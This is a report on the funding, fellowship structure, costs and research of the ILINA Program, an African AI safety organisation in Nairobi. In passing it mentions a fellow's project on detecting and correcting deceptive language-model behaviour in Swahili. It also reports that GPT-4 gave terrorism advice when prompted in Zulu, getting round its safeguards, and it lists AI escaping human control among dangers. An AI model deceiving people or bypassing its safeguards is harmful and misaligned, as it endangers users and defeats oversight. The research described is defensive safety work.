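# Funding of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety fellowship based in Nairobi

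## What the ILINA Program is and how it works

The ILINA Program is a research and training organisation in Nairobi, Kenya. It prepares young Africans to work on AI safety, meaning research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, coordinates it. ILINA's main activity is a yearly Junior Research Fellowship, in which recent graduates attend seminars for a few months and then spend a few more on a supervised research project. ILINA researchers also publish their own work, much of it on what advanced AI could mean for Africa and the rest of the Global South.

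ILINA says on its homepage, *ilinaprogram.org*, that it aims to provide a platform for Africans to learn about AI safety, do research on it and take action. A Tech Policy Press contributor profile of one of its researchers, *Gathoni Ireri*, describes ILINA as an AI governance organisation. Governance here means the laws, institutions and policies that steer how companies and states build and use AI, as distinct from the engineering of the systems. Funders of this work often speak of a talent pipeline, the process of finding newcomers to a field, training them and placing them in jobs. ILINA works at the early end of this process, with people who have a first degree or are about to finish one.

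ILINA receives money through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in and administers grants on a project's behalf. Abungu identified the sponsor as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in a comment on *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund charitable projects. A gift meant for ILINA may therefore go to BERI first, so anyone tracing the programme's income has to search under ILINA, BERI and Abungu.

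### Leadership and researchers

Abungu took his first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and a master's at Harvard Law School. As of August 2026, LawAI's *Cecil Abungu* lists him as coordinator of ILINA, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge and a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI. He has also been a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An older profile, CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, adds that he is a lecturer at Strathmore and an adviser to the AI Futures Fellowship. Neither profile gives the share of his time spent on ILINA, which a funder would want to know before judging how far the programme depends on him.

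Bylines give a partial picture of who else works at ILINA. Abungu, Malonza and Adan all listed it as an affiliation on *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (December 2023), and they thanked Sienka Dounia, among others, for help with the paper. Dounia later co-wrote a longer study, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, February 2026). Five of its nine authors gave an ILINA affiliation: Gathoni Ireri, Abungu, Jean Cheptumo, Dounia and Mark Gitau.

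Four of those five, all except Abungu, also listed the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. These joint affiliations make the cost of ILINA's research harder to estimate, because they don't show which institution paid for the work. The paper's funding note covers only one author, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, whose contribution received support from the British foreign ministry and a Canadian development agency.

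Ireri is a "Junior Research Scholar", as was Grace Chege when she spoke for ILINA at a Brookings Institution event in February 2025. Junior Research Scholars appear to be members of the research team, separate from the Junior Research Fellows who take part in the yearly programme. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) lists other ties to ILINA in its author notes. Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a former ILINA research fellow and by then a master's student at Harvard Law School, and Raqda Sayidali was an ILINA researcher and still an undergraduate at Strathmore.

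ILINA is one of a few African organisations working on AI safety. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) advised the new Africa AI Council to build on existing hubs such as ILINA, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute. Because Abungu co-wrote the brief, it is evidence of how ILINA sees its own place in the field, not an outside endorsement.

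### The yearly round

ILINA numbers its rounds. In its March 2024 call for ILINA 3.0, it wrote that it had run a seminar and a fellowship for the previous two years (ILINA Program, 2024), which puts the first round in 2022. The 2026 round is 5.0, which is consistent with one round a year.

| | 2024 round (3.0) | 2026 round (5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 12 April | 27 February |
| Seminars | Mid-June to late August | April to June |
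| Research project | Early September to late November | August to November |
| Project hours | At least 20 a week | At least 20 a week |
| Setting | Seminar in Nairobi or online | Remote, with occasional meetings in person |
| Fellows | Recent graduates | Graduates, or students finishing a degree by August 2026 |

The 2026 details come from *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website. The text is labelled as AI-generated, so the dates are worth confirming with ILINA, but the timetable follows the same pattern as the one ILINA published for 2024.

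A round starts with an open application, and ILINA seems to want applicants who already have a research question in mind. In 2024 it held two online information sessions and asked fellowship candidates to read its advice on projects before applying. For 2025 it published open questions as starting points for applicants' own projects. The 2026 round has a governance track, whose applicants should have a background in the social sciences or humanities, and a technical track, whose applicants need quantitative skills and Python.

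The program begins with weekly seminars that give participants a common grounding before they start research. In 2024, undergraduates could also take the 12-week seminar without going on to a project, either in person in Nairobi or online from elsewhere in Africa. The 2026 listing does not mention a seminar-only option.

Fellows then work on their projects, each with a mentor, and ILINA pays them a stipend. The minimum of twenty hours a week leaves room for a job or further study. Over the roughly twelve weeks of the 2024 project period, it came to about 240 hours. If the 2026 project fills all four months from August to November, the minimum will be nearly 350 hours, about 45 per cent more than in 2024. Comparisons of cost per fellow between rounds have to allow for this difference.

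### From longtermism to AI

The fellowship began with a broader subject than AI safety. Open Philanthropy, the US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported Abungu in organising a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates from Anglophone Africa. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The grant description is undated and mentions Abungu but not ILINA. It is fairly safe to infer from the organiser and intended participants that it refers to ILINA's early fellowship.

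Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its programme for building a community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risk. Abungu and his co-authors follow Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković in defining such a risk as one that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. Examples include an engineered pandemic and loss of control over advanced AI.

By the third round, in 2024, AI had become the fellowship's main focus. The call for applications was open to people who wanted to work on animal welfare or global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and advances in biology. Applicants could propose work in AI governance, technical AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risks.

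ILINA's organisers were specialising in AI research before their fellowship concentrated on it. In December 2023, Abungu and colleagues published a paper entirely about AI. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore could influence whether the world avoids an AI catastrophe, partly because some of them may host the computing power for training advanced models and partly because developing countries have shaped earlier international agreements.

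ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, which lists the governance questions for the fourth round, covers only AI. Biological risk now appears only in a question about how to ensure that advanced AI systems do not lead to large malicious biological attacks, and animal welfare no longer appears. Other questions ask how existing legal standards could help prevent catastrophe, how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, and how those governments can influence the direction of AI development. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The document retains some of the longtermist starting point, opening with the idea that advanced AI will probably transform the long-term future.

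ILINA's regional focus had also narrowed. The 2023 paper counted Singapore as a Global South country and gave it a leading role. For 2025, ILINA excluded China and the "Asian Tigers", a group that includes Singapore. It suggested research on the remaining countries together, on a region such as sub-Saharan Africa, or on an influential country such as India.

For 2026 the questions became more specific. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* sets out seven research areas, five of them mainly about law or public policy:

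- African AI policymaking
- the effect of EU AI law on the Global South
- whistleblower protection
- AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement
- legal doctrine, including who is liable when AI causes harm
- tests of how people could misuse AI systems
- threat modelling for the Global South

ILINA now wants fellows to work on narrow questions, as its whistleblowing area shows. Existing laws protect employees who report wrongs such as financial fraud or unsafe workplaces, usually only if they had a "reasonable belief" in what they reported. In AI safety, the danger may be speculative and experts may disagree about it, so it is unclear what belief would count as reasonable. ILINA asks fellows to find one unresolved point of this kind, explain why earlier research has not dealt with it, and show who would gain protection and when.

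The area on European law starts from the possibility that the EU's AI Act will shape legislation elsewhere, as earlier European rules have done. Fellows might ask how a country with less capacity to enforce such rules, and perhaps different safety goals, should adapt them. Threat modelling, a more conceptual area, means mapping the steps that could lead to a harm so that someone can interrupt them. ILINA wants fellows to focus on harms that would not occur without frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), using literature reviews and probably expert interviews.

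The word "existential" appears in three of the six items for 2025 but nowhere in the 2026 list. The 2026 list still covers catastrophic risk and biological and chemical hazards, but it also includes surveillance, censorship and the misuse of AI in healthcare, which can cause harm without major advances in AI capability. On Manifund, by contrast, ILINA asked donors for money to help talented Africans into work on "AI x risk", where "x risk" is the common shorthand for existential risk. A donor who read only the 2026 list could therefore form a rather different idea of what the fellowship supports from one who read only the Manifund request.

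### What ILINA means by AI safety

Part of that difference arises because people in the field use the term "AI safety" in wider and narrower senses. In its 2025 list, ILINA uses the narrow sense, describing the AI safety mission as preventing catastrophic or existential risks from materialising. Wiaterek and colleagues, including Abungu, use a wide sense in their brief. They note that no universal definition exists and define AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI systems, which covers biased software as well as machines that escape human control.

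Chege's view in the online discussion recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) fell somewhere between the two. She roughly defined AI safety as research and practical measures to prevent societal harm from frontier AI, including present risks that could grow as the technology advances. In Africa, she said, the work also has to deal with conditions that make those risks hard to address, such as scarce capital, recurring conflict and weak state institutions. She said it also has to give African countries a substantial part in global discussions.

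Another speaker, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies, argued that safety should also include cultural sensitivity, control over local data and environmental sustainability. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student at the University of New South Wales, rejected the existing AI safety movement outright because, he said, it pursues undefined futures and ignores damage already being done, including data centres' use of water and power. His view implies that much of what ILINA asked of its 2025 fellows would be a distraction.

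The most exact definition of severe AI risk from ILINA's researchers is the one Ireri and colleagues adopted in 2026. It covers any AI risk that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic loss equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP. The threshold for deaths and injuries resembles the one in OpenAI's safety framework, but OpenAI's economic threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the ILINA definition, a loss of $5 billion would qualify in a country with a GDP of $100 billion. Measuring losses against GDP keeps the emphasis on large-scale harm while including national disasters that a fixed dollar threshold would miss. The definition would still exclude most of the everyday harms that Ramlal and Kereopa-Yorke had in mind.

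## Finding and adding up the grants

Public records show two grants for ILINA's work, together worth $663,000. Open Philanthropy awarded $294,000 to Abungu for the early fellowship. A 2025 grant round funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn included a recommendation of $369,000 for ILINA through BERI. ILINA also appealed to donors on Manifund, but there is no sign that this raised much. The total may be higher than $663,000, because either funder may have made a more recent grant.

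### Open Philanthropy's grant to Abungu

Open Philanthropy recorded its $294,000 grant under Abungu's name and filed it under global catastrophic risks, so a search limited to AI grants could miss it. The grant belongs in ILINA's total because the fellowship it paid for was very probably an early form of ILINA's.

The undated description was online by May 2024, so the grant was awarded by then. Open Philanthropy's changing names for this area of its work are a weak clue to the date. Open Philanthropy described the aim of a grant that followed one from February 2020 as growing the community researching "humanity's long-run future". By the time of a grant that followed one from January 2023, the area was called "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", according to the description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance*. The wording for Abungu's grant seems to fall between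 the two. An award in about 2022, when ILINA ran its first round, would fit, but this is a guess.

Open Philanthropy sometimes revises a grant amount after publishing it. It now lists $48,736 for a grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism for Jade Leung's work on a longtermist incubator, because $451,264 was returned in March 2023. The original grant must have been $500,000. Abungu's grant has no note saying that any money was returned.

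Open Philanthropy's older grants can appear under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant data from other sites, lists the Existential Risk Alliance grant under Coefficient Giving, although its description of the grant still begins with Open Philanthropy's name. Someone who combines an old list with a new one could therefore count the same grant twice.

Coefficient Giving may have funded ILINA again, so a donor should check the funder's current grants database before treating $294,000 as its total giving to ILINA.

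Results under BERI need particular care because BERI receives money for many projects. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a $400,000 grant from June 2022 for summer fellowships that match promising students with mentors in existential risk research. The money was for a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative programme, though the description sounds a lot like ILINA.

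### The $369,000 from the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists ILINA's larger grant. The fund (SFF) organises rounds in which outside evaluators recommend grants, mostly for Jaan Tallinn to pay. The announcement lists BERI as the receiving charity and "General support of ILINA Program" as the purpose, so ILINA may spend the money on any of its work, including salaries and research, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant was for organising a fellowship.

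BERI is involved because SFF requires non-profit applicants to be charities or to have a charity as host or fiscal sponsor. If BERI charges a fee for administering the grant, ILINA will have somewhat less than $369,000 to spend.

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly as follows:

1. **The applicant asks for early money.** Every application includes a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick award that comes before the main round ends. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, decide on these requests. An applicant who receives a Speculation Grant in time is guaranteed consideration in the main round. Over 95 per cent of the applications that SFF's evaluators considered in past rounds had one.
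2. **Evaluators estimate the value of each extra dollar.** An evaluator might think that the first $100,000 would keep a fellowship open, while the next $100,000 would only make it more comfortable. The evaluator would then give the first amount a much higher value. SFF calls this set of values a marginal utility function. Evaluators discuss the applications with each other and adjust their estimates as the round goes on.
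3. **Tallinn rates the evaluators.** He makes similar estimates of how useful it would be to let each evaluator direct more of his money.
4. **Software combines the estimates.** It simulates many ways of dividing the money among evaluators and applicants, and the results become recommended amounts.
5. **Tallinn makes final changes.** In the 2025 round he could adjust the amounts before settling what he intended to give.

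Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. Six were in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track, which covers ways to use AI to help people with little power, and three in the Freedom Track, which covers the risk of AI concentrating authority in too few hands. Evaluators in all three tracks could consider any application with a guaranteed place. The software also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that recommended grants based on the average of all twelve evaluators' estimates.

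ILINA's $369,000 is the sum of these separate recommendations:

| Who recommended it | For ILINA | For all applicants | ILINA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $203,000 | $14.97 million | 1.4% |
| Fairness Track | $79,000 | $1.80 million | 4.4% |
| Freedom Track | $0 | $13.99 million | 0% |
| Averaged evaluator | $87,000 | $3.58 million | 2.4% |
| Total | $369,000 | $34.33 million | 1.1% |

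The Main Track recommended the most money for ILINA, but the Fairness Track recommended a much larger share of its budget. SFF warns against reading much into such differences, since evaluators often supported applications outside their own track. The Freedom Track recommended nothing, which shows that its three evaluators preferred to fund other applicants, not that they found ILINA unsuitable. SFF marks a recommendation with an asterisk if an evaluator wants to disown it publicly, and ILINA's has none.

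SFF designed its process to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if others are not, so the total also doesn't reflect the evaluators' average opinion of ILINA. Because SFF doesn't publish each evaluator's estimates alongside the results, readers can't tell from the figures whether ILINA had broad support or one or two strong supporters.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 89 organisations recommended for funding in the round. The average per organisation was about $386,000, slightly more than ILINA's. However, a few very large grants raise the average, and about two-thirds of the entries in SFF's list are smaller than ILINA's.

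### How much of the $369,000 was new

ILINA had already been awarded a $210,000 Speculation Grant when SFF announced the results. SFF deducts such a grant from the final recommendation if the recommendation is larger. The announcement therefore added $159,000, for a total of $369,000.

ILINA's Speculation Grant was unusually large. Many applicants in the 2025 list received between $10,000 and $40,000, and only nine received more than ILINA. Speculators approved more than half of ILINA's money from this round before the main evaluation had finished.

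BERI had very probably received the $210,000 by the time of the announcement. SFF reported that it had already distributed $6.15 million of the recommended money as Speculation Grants. Apart from grants that depended on matching donations, only about $50,000 in Speculation Grants remained undistributed, much less than ILINA's award.

It is less certain that ILINA received the other $159,000, which had not been paid when SFF published the list. SFF warned that some recommendations might not become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalise, but there is no particular reason to think that this happened to ILINA. ILINA also did not have to raise matching funds from other donors to receive the full amount. ILINA or BERI could confirm whether the money was paid.

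### SFF's other rounds

ILINA is not in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Three entries totaling $411,000 name BERI as the receiving charity, but the money was for BERI itself, the BERI-DMIP collaboration, and the Oxford China Policy Lab. ILINA may not have applied that year, so its absence is not evidence that evaluators turned it down.

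After the 2025 round, SFF also published a list for other donors, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). It shows which applicants, by the evaluators' estimates, would have received more if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. ILINA does not appear to be on it. The evaluators' figures may still have implied a small increase for ILINA, because SFF left out any increase that was both under $100,000 and under 10 per cent of the applicant's request. The amounts in the list are suggestions to donors, so they do not belong in a count of grants.

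SFF set a 22 April deadline for applications to its main 2026 round and expected to announce the results in September. Despite its success in 2025, ILINA would have had to apply again, probably to different evaluators. Any new award would add to the $663,000, so the 2026 results are relevant to assessing ILINA's present finances.

### The Manifund appeal

ILINA asked for money on Manifund to pay each Junior Research Fellow a $12,000 stipend and to cover travel for conferences and co-working. After at least three months, the appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal.

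The $79,950 shortfall is the goal minus the amount raised, so it doesn't establish either figure on its own. If ILINA had asked for $80,000, donors would have given $50 by that point. If it had asked for $100,000, they would have given $20,050. Abungu asked in a comment how to have the funds sent to BERI, so he evidently expected to receive something. Another commenter, Tzu Kit Chan, wrote that he was "betting on the founder". Neither gave an amount.

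The appeal is marked as approved, with a note in favour of "more diverse fieldbuilding". This approval is for the project and is not evidence of a grant. Until Manifund or ILINA confirms the appeal's date, full goal and final sum, it is safest not to count any money from it in ILINA's income.

### Where a count can go wrong

Searching only for "ILINA" finds the $369,000 from SFF but misses Open Philanthropy's grant to Abungu, which is 44 per cent of the known total. Searching for "BERI" instead includes grants for other projects. BERI is the receiving charity for $1.23 million in SFF's 2025 list, but 70 per cent of that is for the Oxford China Policy Lab and a collaboration called BERI-CLTC.

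Another mistake is to add the Speculation Grant to the final recommendation, which would give ILINA $579,000 from the 2025 round. Only the larger of the two figures counts. For ILINA, that is the final recommendation. For the researcher James Payor, in the same round, it is the Speculation Grant, which was $210,000 compared with a final recommendation of $202,000.

The word "recommended" can also mislead, because it does not show whether a recipient has the money. SFF uses it for money that Tallinn still has to pay. Open Philanthropy also uses it for its grants, including the one to the Centre for Effective Altruism, even though most of that money had been paid and then returned.

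A search for Abungu's name also brings up grants for work other than ILINA. He received $5,000 for a course in 2021. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced $160,000 for a book. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, so a separate check is needed on whether the book grant was paid.

Counting the Speculation Grant twice and including Abungu's two other grants would raise the total from $663,000 to $1,038,000, which is 57 per cent too high.

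### The known total

| Funder | Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | By May 2024 | Cecil Abungu | Research fellowship | $294,000 | Published grant, with no revision noted |
| SFF (Speculation Grant) | Before the 2025 results | BERI, for ILINA | General support | $210,000 | Very probably paid |
| SFF (remainder) | 2025 | BERI, for ILINA | General support | $159,000 | Recommended, payment unconfirmed |
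| **Total** | | | | **$663,000** | |

About $504,000 of the $663,000 total is reasonably secure, and the remaining $159,000 depends on Tallinn having completed the grant. The total excludes anything raised on Manifund, any award from SFF's 2026 round, any later grant from Coefficient Giving, private gifts, and support from universities, which may have partly funded researchers with a second affiliation. The two grants date from different stages of a programme that has run since 2022, and neither funder's entry gives the period over which ILINA was to spend the money, so the total should not be read as a yearly budget.

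## What the money paid for: fellows, costs and research

ILINA seems to have spent its grants mainly on a fellowship and a research staff. Outsiders can estimate what one fellow costs but don't know the number of fellows, so they can't yet work out how the $663,000 divides between the fellowship and the staff.

### How many fellows

ILINA's calls, research questions and listings for its last three rounds do not include the number of fellows, and there is almost no public record of the first two rounds.

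| Round | Stipend | Number of fellows | Their countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 | $3,500 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026 | $5,000 | Unknown | At least one fellow works in Kenya |

Other sources identify three people as fellows. Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a fellow at some point before December 2024. A footnote in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* (February 2025) identifies Sienka Dounia as another and gives ILINA's full name as the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa. The third, a 2026 fellow, describes a technical project on a personal web page, *Now* (2026), and also does research for Amnesty International Kenya. Other people with positions at ILINA, such as Gathoni Ireri and Grace Chege, may have started as fellows, but their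 profiles don't mention it.

The Manifund appeal is weak evidence of cohort size. The $79,950 that ILINA still needed would pay six of the proposed $12,000 stipends and leave $7,950 for travel. If ILINA meant to use the money only to raise existing stipends from $5,000 to $12,000, it would cover 11 fellows. A cohort of six to 11 is therefore plausible, but the full fundraising goal is unknown and the appeal could have covered more than one round.

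Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out 12 weekly classes for May to August 2025. The course starts with how computers and deep learning work, then covers whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and whether people overstate the danger. Later classes cover company safety policies, audits, controls on computing power, access to information about AI systems, and legal liability. The last three teach research skills, from choosing a question to promoting the finished work. Participants need no legal training, although the readings include articles of the EU's AI Act. Abungu told them that most examples would come from the United States and the EU, so the African focus of ILINA's research has to come mainly from the projects.

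### The cost of a fellow

The stipend rose by 43 per cent, from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026. The minimum project time rose by about 45 per cent, so the hourly rate stayed almost the same.

| | Stipend | Minimum project hours | Stipend per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3,500 | About 240 | $14.60 |
| 2026 | $5,000 | About 350 | $14.30 |
| Manifund proposal | $12,000 | About 350, if unchanged | $34.30 |

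These rates don't count time spent on the seminars. If classes and reading took four hours a week, the rate would be a little over $12 an hour in both years. Fellows who work more than the minimum also earn less per hour.

The proposed $12,000 would be a pay rise. ILINA told donors on Manifund that it wanted to match other fellowships on existential risk from AI, and the total is in the usual range. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, pays £12,000 for a fellowship of about 12 weeks in London, according to Opportunities for Youth's *DC Fellowship 2025-26 by GovAI* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers $15,000 for three months, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026).

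But the think tank's fellows work full-time. At 40 hours a week, they earn about $29 an hour, less than ILINA's fellows would earn on a $12,000 stipend if they worked only the current minimum hours. If ILINA made its four-month project full-time, its fellows would earn about $17 an hour on that stipend. A donor considering the higher stipend would need to know how many hours ILINA would expect.

A stipend is also only part of what a fellow costs. The most useful comparison is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Its organisers put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow in their own appeal on Manifund, which breaks down as follows:

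| Item | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation and meals | 14% | $2,870 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Other operating overhead | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing power | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

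The full cost may be even higher. AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support, which may have paid for some of the staff time spent on the fellowship. The budget also has no line for paying mentors.

ILINA's fellowship is mostly remote, so it should spend little on accommodation, meals and office space. A rough estimate of its full cost is $10,600 per fellow. This adds Cape Town's amounts for research managers, travel, overhead and computing to ILINA's 2026 stipend of $5,000, and applies the same percentages for the sponsor's fee and the buffer. With a $12,000 stipend, the estimate rises to about $18,700. Salaries in Nairobi may differ from those in Cape Town, and ILINA supports its fellows for longer, so its own budget should replace these figures once a donor can get it.

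ILINA's fellowship is for Africans, whereas Cape Town's also took fellows from elsewhere. Cape Town had funding for six fellows when it made its appeal and eventually took ten, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (June 2026). The ten came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. The cost per African fellow, which matters more to a donor who wants to train African researchers, was therefore higher in Cape Town than the cost per place.

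### Why a grant divided by fellows gives the wrong answer

Dividing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $369,000 grant to ILINA by the number of fellows would greatly overstate the cost of each fellow.

If ILINA trained ten fellows in the year it received the grant, dividing the grant by ten would give $36,900 per fellow. But at $10,600 each, the fellows would cost only $106,000. Because the grant was for general support, ILINA could spend the other $263,000 on staff researchers, events or a later round. Attributing all of that money to the fellows would include the cost of the staff's papers without counting the papers as a result of the grant.

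Open Philanthropy's $294,000 was for a fellowship, so dividing it by the number of fellows makes more sense. But it would have covered 84 stipends at the 2024 rate, which suggests it also paid for organisers or several rounds. An evaluator would need to know which rounds it covered. A count of fellows also leaves out any undergraduates who took only the 2024 seminar.

The fairest estimate of the cost per fellow would divide ILINA's actual spending on one round of the fellowship, including a share of Abungu's and the mentors' time, by the number of fellows who finished their projects. The rest of the budget should be judged by the research it funded.

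### Research from the fellowship

*Now* describes the best-documented project by a fellow. The fellow is trying to use activation steering to build "runtime safety governors", controls that detect and correct deceptive behaviour while a language model is running. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies a behaviour such as deception, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to change what the model does.

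The project tests whether such controls still work in Swahili. A pattern found in English text might not appear in the same form when the model works in another language, so a control that seemed reliable in English could leave Swahili speakers less protected. Wiaterek and colleagues note that users can more easily get around a model's safeguards in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu.

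With a clear result, developers would know whether they can rely on the English controls or have to test each language. But in May 2026 the fellow was still building the system and had no results to report. ILINA's main project period did not start until August.

Technical projects like this one may also need more computing power than ILINA's stipend can buy. The Brookings essay on open-access AI cites a survey of African data scientists in which only 1 per cent had a graphics processor on their own premises and 4 per cent paid for cloud access. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools with usage limits. Cape Town set aside about $410 per fellow for computing, while ILINA mentioned only stipends and travel in its Manifund appeal.

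### Research by staff

Most of the published work connected to ILINA comes from its staff. The clearest example is a 2023 paper in which Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, all from ILINA, argued that researchers studying how to prevent an AI catastrophe had concentrated too much on the United States, China and Europe.

Part of their case depends on how companies build AI. Hosting computing power is one source of influence, and India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Local developers could also modify powerful models that companies had released openly, perhaps making them more dangerous. Many models depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce more of the answers that human raters prefer. A country where many raters work could regulate that stage of training.

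The rest of the case concerns international agreements. Developing countries changed the climate policy debate by arguing that a low-carbon transition would hold back economic growth, and the patent debate by arguing that public health should come first. Abungu and his co-authors suggested that if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, they could obstruct strict safety rules, so their view of AI matters.

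The paper makes an argument but does not test it. It assumes that readers already find an AI catastrophe plausible, and the part on agreements relies on analogies with earlier negotiations. Its leading examples are India, Singapore and Brazil, so it covers the influence of African governments less than ILINA's location might suggest.

Ireri works on policies to reduce the risk of AI manipulating people, according to her Tech Policy Press profile, which doesn't describe any findings. She has a psychology degree, and ILINA included tests of persuasion and manipulation among its research areas for 2026 fellows. Her best-documented research is the 2026 study of Africa-centric safety evaluations, whose cost ILINA may have shared with the University of Cape Town.

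The Brookings essay on open-access AI is probably staff work too, as *ilinaprogram.org* links to it. It argues that sharing AI models is not enough for African researchers to take a full part in safety work. Companies decide who gets access to a model, and Dounia told the essay's author that his requests for access had met with scepticism. The essay recommends that African researchers specialise in tests that companies need but rarely do, such as tests in African languages, and use this expertise to negotiate for access. The Swahili project fits this advice closely.

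### Joint work with other organisations

Some of ILINA's most visible publications involved several institutions. Abungu and colleagues published their 2024 paper on highly capable AI with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Iradukunda was joint lead author, Sayidali was also an author, and the other two authors worked for the think tank and for GovAI.

They set out six dangers for the Global South: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and AI that escapes human control. The economic argument is that many poorer countries earn export income from cheap labour in factories, telemarketing and IT services. If AI and robots make this work even cheaper, companies in rich countries could move it back home. Poorer countries would then lose that income, while the profits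 from AI went to the countries that develop it.

The paper compiles other people's research and forecasts but does not estimate how likely each danger is. It is useful to ILINA's field as an overview of the problem. Abungu's 2025 syllabus lists it as suggested reading, so the seminar also makes some use of ILINA's own research.

In the more practical 2025 Brookings brief, Wiaterek and her co-authors recommended that the Africa AI Council quickly bring existing experts together in a temporary working group. The group would help African countries agree on a common position and represent the council in international talks. A permanent regional task force would follow, checking whether AI systems in use meet safety standards and giving governments research on local risks. The authors preferred a regional body because national ones could take one or two years to set up, and few countries have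 enough specialists.

The brief names a specific organisation that could act on its advice, so its influence is easier to check than a general paper's. An evaluator could ask whether the council has created the working group and whether anyone there used the brief. ILINA's share of the credit is harder to determine because Abungu was one of three authors and Brookings identified him as a Cambridge doctoral student.

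ILINA's share is smaller still in reports with long author lists. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, including Abungu. *Voice and Access in AI*, an Oxford white paper from October 2024, has 12, also including him. Both show that other researchers want to work with him, but counting either paper as a full ILINA publication would exaggerate what ILINA's grants paid for.

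### Where alumni went

In its 2024 call, the ILINA Program said its alumni had gone on to the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. It told donors on Manifund that it had a "creditable record" of helping Africans into leading AI governance organisations. It gave no names or numbers in either place, so the 2024 statement could be true with only one alumnus in each programme.

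The GovAI fellowship is the strongest sign of quality of the three. Fellows do independent research under an experienced supervisor, and former fellows have moved to governments, leading AI companies and think tanks, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. The AI Futures Fellowship is less independent evidence because Abungu advises it. The Animal Advocacy Africa programme reflects ILINA's earlier, broader focus and should not count as a placement in AI safety.

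While studying at Harvard, Iradukunda held a policy fellowship with the university's AI safety student group. Dounia took part in both ILINA and AI Futures, and by January 2025 he was a research associate at ILINA, specialising in technical alignment. ILINA has therefore kept at least one former fellow in the field, although by employing him itself.

Malonza's career also shows ILINA's links with other institutions. CSER's profile *Michelle Malonza* describes Malonza as a research associate on ILINA's Studies in Transformative AI project and a former AI Futures fellow. Malonza was due to spend time at Cambridge on OpenAI-funded research into how democracies can use AI responsibly in critical infrastructure. The profile does not mention an ILINA fellowship, so this is better counted as a staff career than as a result of the fellowship.

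### What difference the fellowship made

Even a complete list of placements would not show how much difference ILINA made. The program tries to select talented people, who often do well anyway. A graduate who can win a place at Harvard, for example, might have found a route into AI governance without the fellowship.

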